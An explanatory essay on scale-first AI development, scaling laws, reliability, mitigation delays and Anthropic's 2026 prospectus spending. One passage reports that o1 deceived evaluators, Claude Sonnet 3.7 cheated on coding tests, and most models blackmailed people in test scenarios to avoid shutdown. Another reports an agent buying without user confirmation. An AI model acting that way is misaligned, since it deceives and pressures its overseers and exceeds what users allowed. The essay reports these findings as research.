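# Why AI developers put scale first, and how long research fixes take to reach deployed language models

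## What do scale, reliability and mitigation mean, and how do developers earn money?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text, such as answers, summaries or code. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of the progress of the past decade came from larger training runs, which used more compute. Compute means the computing work and the chips and data centres that do it.

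Language models still invent information, write flawed code and give misleading advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts. In the report's assessment, current techniques lower the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes settings. Researchers have published many methods for reducing such failures, but critics say frontier developers spend on compute first and adopt these methods late because doing so is profitable. This is called scale-first development, which means prioritizing growth in compute over reliability and safety methods when allocating money, staff and time. Judging this criticism requires knowing what more compute achieves.

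### Training and inference

Developers build a model in stages and use compute differently in each. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. For text, the model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the next guess slightly better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With more compute, developers can use more parameters, more text, or both. The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but may ignore instructions or produce harmful text.

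Post-training turns the base model into something that people can use. Developers train it on worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that turn out well (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from people who compare two answers, or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. More compute gives the model more attempts to learn from. Post-training has relied heavily on human labour and less on compute, but the balance is shifting. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that compute of this kind grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3.

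Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests. More compute for inference lets a developer serve more users or have the model do more work on each answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it replies, and every step takes computing time. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reports that the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest for American school students rose with more attempts. It solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. These are the developer's own figures for an early reasoning model. A developer also pays for a pre-training run once, but pays for inference on every request.

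### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as model size, data and compute grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their measure of error was the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss followed a power law:

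L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant from the fit. Increasing C tenfold multiplies L by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67. A second tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38, and halving the original loss to 1.50 would take about a million times the original compute. Each 11% cut needs ten times as much added compute as the one before. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling only the parameters or only the data lowers the loss by just a few percent. Still, the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a company could plan around it. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, before the loss reaches zero.

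The scaling law describes next-token loss averaged over a large amount of text. It doesn't show how often answers to customers are correct, so whether scale improves reliability is a separate question.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) corrected earlier advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Under the earlier fit, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. The paper's experiments supported scaling both equally, making each about 3.2 times as large. Its test model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text. With the same training compute, Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and cost less to run.

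Scaling has since spread to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning at inference. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) lists these and pre-training as the three axes along which the company tracks its model. The curves differ in shape. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, in which the share of solved problems climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run closely matched the second half. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to their curve, no amount of compute with the old recipe would have closed that gap.

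*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule: performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Most training runs stop well short of the S-curve's ceiling, so both rules fit the observed data closely. Forecasts from these rules were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable for coding and planning.

### The same score, two kinds of failure

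Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct, predictable results and how well it signals when it may be wrong. It differs from capability, which an average score measures.

Two systems that read invoices might each score 90%. System A reads every printed invoice correctly but misreads every handwritten one, and a tenth of the invoices are handwritten. System B misreads one invoice in ten, at random. An office that uses A can send only the handwritten invoices to a clerk, but with B the clerk has to check every invoice because any of them could be wrong.

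Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over several runs. System A scores 1.0, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task, and System B scores 0.64, because p is always 0.9. A system that is always wrong would also score 1.0, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

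Consistency also has a drawback. If the office runs B three times on each invoice and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to about 97%, because B's errors are random. Rerunning A only repeats its errors. If nobody has noticed that handwriting causes them, A is arguably more dangerous than B, since the matching answers make a wrong figure look right.

Real models lie somewhere between A and B. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, has two versions of the paperwork for each question. A mistake on the first version made a mistake on the second 10.7 times as likely for Google's Gemini, and 3.0 to 6.8 times as likely for the other models. If errors were independent, the ratio would be 1. The errors therefore cluster on the same cases, but this does not prove a fixed false belief, because some of the clustering may only mean that certain questions are hard.

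Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The others are robustness (whether a reworded request still works), predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success) and safety (how much damage a failure does). Predictability is directly relevant to hallucination, where a model presents a false statement as fact. Users would often prefer the model to abstain instead, by replying that it does not know. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) would count abstaining or calling in a person as reliable behaviour when a system detects a gap in its reasoning. A plain accuracy score gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

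### Where a fix can act

A mitigation is a method meant to reduce a known failure or harm of a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has catalogued those that its members use or study against severe dangers such as help with weapons. Mitigations against everyday errors act in the same places:

- Training data: developers filter out documents on weapons development before pre-training. Too broad a filter also strips out knowledge that medicine and science need.
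- Post-training: developers fine-tune the model on examples of refusal. Later fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the effect.
- Output filters and monitors: a separate program, called a classifier, checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
- Product design: a shopping agent asks the user to confirm before it buys. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without that confirmation.
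- Release process: the developer opens the model to a small group first and widens access in stages.

Developers usually combine several mitigations. Meta credits Muse Spark's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered pre-training data, safety-focused post-training and guardrails in the surrounding system. How soon a mitigation can reach users depends partly on where it acts. A new filter on pre-training data reaches them only with a freshly pre-trained model, but developers can add a new output filter to a model already in service. Either can carry an alignment tax, which is the money, speed, capability or user satisfaction lost by using a mitigation.

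### Who pays for a wrong answer

Frontier developers draw money mainly from subscriptions, use-based sales to businesses and investment capital, and an error costs them something different under each.

Subscribers pay a flat fee for any number of questions within the plan's limits, and the fee stays the same when an answer is wrong. A subscriber who gets a wrong answer loses time, or acts on it and bears the consequences. The developer also loses, though less directly, because a second attempt uses compute without bringing in extra revenue, and a dissatisfied subscriber can cancel.

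Businesses that build a model into their own products often pay by the token. Meta charges developers between $0.15 and $4.25 per million tokens for muse-spark-1.3, depending on the kind of token. Businesses pay for wrong answers as well as right ones, and pay again when they retry. Errors therefore hurt the business customer first, since it pays for useless output and for staff to check the rest, and has to answer to its own clients.

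Pan and colleagues mention two cases that show how far from the developer an error can cause trouble. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, and the claim was against the airline. Deloitte Australia prepared a government report containing references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Neither case settles how a business and its software supplier share the loss, and a contract can move part of it back to the developer. The stronger pressure on the developer is probably commercial, since a business that measures error rates can switch to another supplier.

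Investors pay for a share of future profits, so no single answer from a model changes how much they have invested. Errors affect them only once lost customers, lawsuits or new rules lower the profits they expect. Until then, the harm falls on users and their clients. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that falls on people other than the company whose decision causes it.

### Two ways to measure delay

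Assessing the charge that developers adopt fixes late requires measuring the delay. The deployment lag is the time from the first public description of a working mitigation to its first disclosed use in a public product. The diffusion lag starts on the same date and ends when most frontier developers use the method by default.

Suppose a university group publishes a method in January 2022. One developer reports in January 2023 that its chatbot uses the method, and by July 2024 three of the five leading developers have switched it on for all users. The deployment lag is 12 months, and the diffusion lag is 30 months.

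Both figures depend on what companies disclose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models. A company that uses a method for a year before reporting it will look a year slower than it was. The lag can also look too short if a developer publishes a method and releases it at the same time. When OpenAI announced o1, it described a way to teach the model to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, and it released an early version of the model in ChatGPT the same day. If nobody had described the method before, its deployment lag is zero, however long OpenAI had worked on it.

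## What exactly do critics claim, and what do developers answer?

A method may take 30 months to reach most chatbots because companies preferred to spend on something else, because it failed on larger models, or because few users needed it. The length of the delay does not show which reason applies. Critics who say that developers put scale first often make four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

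| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most resources go to scale. | Accounts in which most money, chips and staff time go to larger training runs | Accounts in which most go to other things, such as serving customers or making answers dependable |
| Developers leave known fixes unused. | A published method that works on current models at a bearable cost, and that leading products still lack years later | Methods that reach products within months, or that fail when other teams try them |
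| The reason is commercial, not technical. | Internal records of managers turning down a working fix to protect revenue or a launch date | Tests in which the fix breaks down on large models, or equally long delays at developers with nothing to sell |
| Users would be better off if fixes came first. | Trials in which an older model with the fix serves people better than a newer one without it | Trials in which the newer model does less harm even without the fix |

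A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. An output filter may cost very little compared with a training run, so a developer could adopt every known fix and still spend nearly all its money on scale. A low share of spending on mitigations is therefore weak evidence that fixes go unused. A fix may also work on the small models that a university can afford but fail on a commercial one, which would give the developer a technical reason to leave it out, whatever its commercial motives.

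The critics' claim that users lose out when developers put scale first is strongest where a developer could have both built a larger model and applied the fix. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and a fix would reduce this to 7. The next, larger model gets 6 wrong without the fix. If the staff have time for only one of the two, users gain more from the larger model. But if the staff have time for both, and the fix also removes three in ten of the larger model's errors, only about 4 answers in 100 would be wrong, and users lose if the developer leaves out the fix.

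### Complaints about scaling as a method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that scaling laws measure the wrong thing. Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models predict text better. Marcus replied that predicting words is not comprehension, and that the laws were observations that might stop holding. He and the computer scientist Ernie Davis had given OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus also cited a 2022 conclusion by Google researchers that larger models of this type were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

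Three years later, Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into scaling, betting that more data and chips would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most mental work. His main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said that it had 15 times the compute of its predecessor, yet it gave Marcus a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. This one example shows that the problem persisted after a large increase in compute, but not whether such inventions had become rarer.

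Marcus clearly holds that most resources go to scale and that some of the money would do more good elsewhere. He gives much less support to the claim that developers leave known fixes unused. In 2022 he wrote that researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere were trying desperately to patch toxic language and misinformation, and had so far "come up dry". He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and variables of ordinary software. He had some evidence for this from a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that changes with every play, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. But his proposal was a direction for research, not a finished method for stopping a chatbot from inventing facts. In 2025 he still thought that reliable AI would probably need new ideas. If so, developers can hardly have had a working fix that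 they chose not to use.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, also thinks that something is missing. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to research. He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He described a programming assistant that fixes one bug, introduces a second, and brings back the first when the user complains. He said the deeper fault is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they carry less of what they learn in one setting over to another.

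Readers took this to mean that scaling was over. Within days Sutskever corrected them, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, objects to the design of language models. The Decoder reported on his debate with Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, shortly before LeCun left Meta. LeCun argued that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but that nobody can list every way a video scene might continue. He wants systems, which he calls world models, that predict an abstract description of what will happen. He accepts that language models are useful in the meantime. Brown saw no sign that language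 models' improvement was levelling off.

LeCun objects to more than scale. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025), he also dismissed synthetic data, hired human trainers and new adjustments to reinforcement learning as a route to superintelligence. Many published mitigations are post-training changes of this sort. LeCun was talking about superintelligence, so he may well agree that such changes give customers fewer wrong answers, but his remarks give little support to the claim that developers should have put them first.

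Both men also have a stake in the answer. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, announced over $1 billion in funding, according to Brown University (2026), and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach. They may still be right, but their criticism of the mainstream approach is no more disinterested than developers' defence of it.

### Complaints about what companies choose

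Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in May 2024. He had led the company's work on alignment, which is research into making AI systems act as people intend. He and Sutskever had also headed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more intelligent than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his parting statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he described his team as "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI defended its safety practices that weekend.

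Leike saw from the inside how OpenAI divided its resources, so his statement is better evidence of its priorities than an outsider's guess. But it is one side of a dispute at one company, and it concerns preparation for future systems, not hallucinations in the chatbot OpenAI had at the time. If his team lacked the compute to finish its research, OpenAI may have ended up with fewer safety methods, which is different from declining to use a method that worked.

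Some critics think that a dispute like this one was bound to end in favour of products, and that people should treat AI labs as ordinary corporations, whatever the founders intended. They argue that only large technology companies and investors can pay for the compute needed to stay at the frontier, and that these funders expect a return. A developer that might shelve a model worth billions for altruistic reasons is a worse investment than a rival that would release it. The money therefore moves to the rival, and only developers that act to maximise profit remain at the frontier.

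Developers worry that an AI system trained on an imperfect goal will pursue that goal at people's expense. *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* (2024) argues that the same worry applies to AI companies, which also have an imperfect goal because they must please investors and attract users. A Google DeepMind employee replied that many of the same criticisms would apply to individual safety researchers. The author agreed, but thought that misaligned incentives matter more in an organisation with far more money and power.

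The profit argument is harder to apply to technical fixes, because companies can profit from those too. A model that follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes is a better product. If profit determines which fixes developers adopt, they should be quick to adopt those that paying customers notice and slower to adopt equally difficult ones that mainly protect other people. Equally slow adoption of both kinds would be evidence against the commercial explanation, as would quick adoption of fixes that no customer asked for. Leike's statement can't settle this, because he described an order of priorities without comparing one fix with another.

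Sutskever offers a further reason why companies prefer scale, which is partly commercial and partly technical. In the interview with Patel, he said that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that buys more data and compute knows that its model will improve, whereas one that pays for research may get nothing. The preference for a safe investment is commercial, but the investment is safe because scaling laws have held, which is a technical fact.

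### The case for putting scale first

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a historical case for prioritizing scale. Rich Sutton, a specialist in reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern repeatedly. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Later the gains level off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes their approach. The general methods he means are search, in which a program examines huge numbers of possibilities, and learning from data.

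Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the one that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who plans around today's computers will choose clever shortcuts, but over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available and makes them unnecessary. Work on these shortcuts also competes for researchers' time with work on methods that use more computing.

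A developer can extend Sutton's argument to say that a fix for today's model may be obsolete in the next. There is little reason to spend six months writing rules to catch one type of error if the next model will not make it. Sutton doesn't make this argument himself. He writes about making programs more capable and never mentions safety. His cases are also easier, because the program's goal matches what people want from it. A chess program searches for winning moves, which is what everybody wants it to do, whereas a language model in pre-training learns to predict text and its users want true answers. More compute improves the prediction, but Marcus disputes whether it also makes the answers true.

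Even if every fix eventually becomes obsolete, a developer may still have good reason to use it. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and that help matters to a customer who relies on an answer this week. Suppose a developer replaces its model every 12 months and a fix works only on the model it was made for. A fix installed after two months protects users for ten months, but one installed after ten months protects them for only two and hardly seems worth the trouble. If the developer then rejected the fix because it would soon be obsolete, the short time remaining would be largely the result of its own delay.

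Many fixes are also more durable than hand-written rules. Leike, who was working at Anthropic by January 2026, described its experience in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025, he had been worried by models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 deceived people at high rates in evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests. In constructed scenarios, most models of that period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added worked examples, practice tasks and artificially generated data for the model that assigns rewards. The behaviour these changes targeted fell to essentially zero in the company's tests starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and had stayed there when Leike wrote. The additions were training data, so they used learning, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, and the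 company could carry them over to later models.

Developers can cite Leike's account as evidence that they fixed a serious fault within months while still scaling up. Critics can answer that Leike describes the interventions as simple, which makes leaving them out hard to excuse. His account rests entirely on Anthropic's own measurements. In the company's broader audits, one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result, a method Leike calls very imperfect. He also expects many current techniques to stop working in the same way once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, which supports the argument from obsolescence to some extent for future systems.

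Safety research gives developers another reason to build the largest models. Researchers cannot study how a highly trained reasoning model deceives people by examining a model too weak to deceive anyone. Frontier models also do part of the research. According to Leike, Claude reads most of the transcripts that Anthropic's alignment researchers once read themselves. In an informal poll in late 2025, those researchers' managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

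Researchers can show that an idea is good on modest hardware. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. Patel objected that people took up the transformer because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Small models may therefore be enough to discover a fix, but researchers need a large one to show that it will work in a product. That is a good argument for giving researchers access to frontier models, but not for releasing such a model to the public before applying the fixes that the company already has.

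Patel made the developers' case for release. He argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and that AI should be no different. Sutskever has moved towards this view and now considers it more important to release AI step by step. If they are right, users could be worse off with a developer that perfected each fix in private before releasing anything. But using aircraft made them safer only because engineers fixed the problems that crashes revealed. The comparison supports releasing early and repairing quickly, so it does little to justify delaying a known fix.

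Finally, defenders dispute how the spending is counted. A total labelled "AI capabilities" can include security, monitoring, data protection, the cleaning of training data and work on making models follow instructions. Engineers in ordinary commercial AI projects may spend much of their time on this work without anyone calling it safety research. Comparing a safety team's budget with everything else a company spends would then understate the company's work on reliability, perhaps badly. But a company could also overstate its safety spending by counting the whole cost of training a model to follow instructions, since that training also makes the model easier to sell. Sutskever adds that developers earmark much of the money they raise for inference, such as answering customers' questions, so spending on compute doesn't necessarily pay for a larger model.

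### Did scaling hit a wall?

Some of the sceptics' forecasts have held up better than others. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning might already be running into its limits. Language models kept getting better at mathematics, programming and other difficult work through September 2026, so his claim was wrong if it meant that they would soon stop improving. Leike reports that Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude wrote nearly all of it a year later. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun granted that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them essentially useless for video and industrial sensors.

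In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus has since described the 2022 essay as an explanation of why scaling would not lead to AGI. That forecast is harder to check, because researchers don't agree on what counts as AGI or as scaling. By 2025 developers were putting a growing part of their compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Believers in scale can present this as another success for compute. Marcus can reply that he was writing about "pure" scaling of data and chips, and that developers changed their methods because pure scaling no longer brought the gains it once had. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever asked whether a whole new way of training models would be scaling or simply a use of resources, and he thought the line had become somewhat ambiguous.

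In February 2025, Marcus predicted more specifically that extra reasoning time would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that hallucinations would persist. The evidence up to early 2026 fits this fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models still invented information. Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work without a clear right answer, even though much of its research in 2025 focused on supervising advanced models on such tasks. Marcus also told readers to expect a major financial correction, "possibly soon". This had not happened by early October 2026, although investors may yet fail to recover their money. Enthusiasts have also made predictions that did not come true on time. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person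 by about the end of 2025, but a month before that date Sutskever was describing assistants that put back bugs they had just removed.

Better models don't affect the first two claims in the thesis, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show how a company divides its budget or whether its product lacks a published method. The results matter a little for the question of motive. Scaling kept improving models, so companies had a technical reason to buy compute, and critics can't attribute the whole decision to hype or greed. The results matter most for the claim about users. Putting scale first may have benefited users if larger models also make fewer harmful mistakes, but it may have left them worse off if only the average score rises.

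## Where do the money, the compute and the research effort go?

Testing the critics' claim that most resources go to scale requires company accounts, and for years outsiders had almost none. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with enormous numbers of chips, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, points out that only part of that capacity goes to the laboratories. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic was the first stand-alone frontier developer to do so.

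### What Anthropic uses its compute for

Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but this had little to do with its spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss for Anthropic.

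Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divided this bill by use, partly from Anthropic's own figures and partly by estimate:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Prospectus |
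| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |

Serving paying customers therefore accounted for at most about 27% of the bill, down from 44% a year earlier. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026) reports that the Financial Times put the share at about 25%. About two thirds went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That internal use is also inference, and it may be large, since Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. "Research and development" therefore covers more than training runs.

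Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had available. It runs all its chips as one shared pool, so it could presumably have moved some of them from research to paying customers. Keeping most of the pool for research is good evidence that the company values its next models above extra sales of the current ones. It is harder to tell whether it values larger models above more reliable ones, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving. None of its three main cost lines (cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing) separates out safety work either.

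Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter results. Revenue was $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026), close to the $16.8 billion that Understanding AI (2026) had taken from press reports a week earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion in charges for a donation programme.

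Anthropic's spending on compute fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). The company had ordered most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill did not rise with the surge in demand. In the third quarter the ratio rose to about 58%.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses, or about 55%, on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The rest included the pay of about 5,300 employees and the fees of the cloud companies that resell Claude. The critics' first claim therefore holds for Anthropic in 2026 if "scale" means compute, but it is less certain if "scale" means larger training runs.

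### Why the totals for future compute differ

Anthropic has promised to buy or lease far more compute than it uses now. Published totals range from $417 billion to $895 billion because they cover different contracts at different dates.

The second-lowest total comes from a draft prospectus that leaked around the end of September. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) reported it as $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The $417 billion figure came later from Bloomberg, and Hindustan Times repeated it.

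| Total | Who calculated it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Bloomberg | Agreements made since the end of 2025 |
| $518 billion | Anthropic, in the leaked draft | Infrastructure spending over about ten years |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal with an amount in the October prospectus, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in the November amendment | Purchases and leases signed by 30 September or afterwards |

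Individual deals explain the step from $518 billion to $782 billion. According to Inc. Russia, relaying a Reuters report, the main amounts in the draft are $161.2 billion that Anthropic would pay to lease equipment from the chip designer Broadcom, at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, up to $84.5 billion to xAI and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. These add up to about $498 billion. An agreement with the chipmaker AMD, which Tom's Hardware puts at more than $20 billion, would account for the rest.

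By October three of these amounts had grown by a combined $53 billion. The maximum for xAI, which Tom's Hardware calls SpaceXAI, was $120.5 billion, and the minimums for Google and Microsoft were $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion. The October prospectus also gave amounts for Nvidia chips from two smaller suppliers, Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). Later deliveries of Google's chips, which Anthropic could only estimate, would cost another $125–150 billion. These three items add at least $211 billion, which brings the total to $782 billion.

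This sum is still about $90–115 billion short of the November total. Some of the gap probably comes from contracts signed after September, and some from deals that the October prospectus mentioned but didn't describe.

Bloomberg's $417 billion figure leaves out older agreements, but these cannot account for the whole difference. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about $55 billion in minimum purchases and $50 billion in leases that had not yet begun. Adding both brings the total to only $522 billion. Bloomberg may also have left out contracts that Anthropic can cancel and amounts that Anthropic had only estimated.

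Some of the commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums even if it leaves the capacity unused, but it can leave the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The payments are spread over many years, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. The commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects to keep increasing its compute. But because it uses its chips as one pool, it could later use the same capacity to train a larger model, answer customers' requests or run safety tests, so the commitments are weak evidence of how it will use that compute.

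Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private share sale raised another $26 billion from investors including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Together, the two sales would cover the first 12 months of payments one and a half times, but only about 12% of the $895.4 billion. Several of the private investors also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so some of their money will probably come back to them.

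### How little goes into the final training run

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI started from a higher level. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

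OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so its spending by purpose is known only from estimates. For 2024, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years, which may be why Epoch's own total for research and development is higher than the press figures suggest. Epoch then separately estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produce the versions of models that the company releases. Before a final run, developers do smaller "derisking" runs to test whether a design works.

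Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. AIgazine, summarising the same estimate, adds about $2 billion for inference, not counting the infrastructure Microsoft used when it ran OpenAI's models itself. Final training runs would then be about 7% of a total of $7 billion in compute spending.

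If Epoch's estimate is roughly right, OpenAI did not put most of its compute into ever larger final runs. But scaling experiments prepare for larger runs, so counting only final runs understates spending on scale. The remaining $4.5 billion could include experiments on making models larger and on making them hallucinate less, and the estimate does not separate the two. It also covers only one company in one year, as Epoch acknowledges.

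Patel guessed in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that inference had since grown from about a quarter of the compute bill to half or more. At Anthropic, however, the share spent on serving customers fell. Patel also argued that developers would resist a rise because using most of their compute for inference would imply that better models are no longer worth the investment, which developers do not believe.

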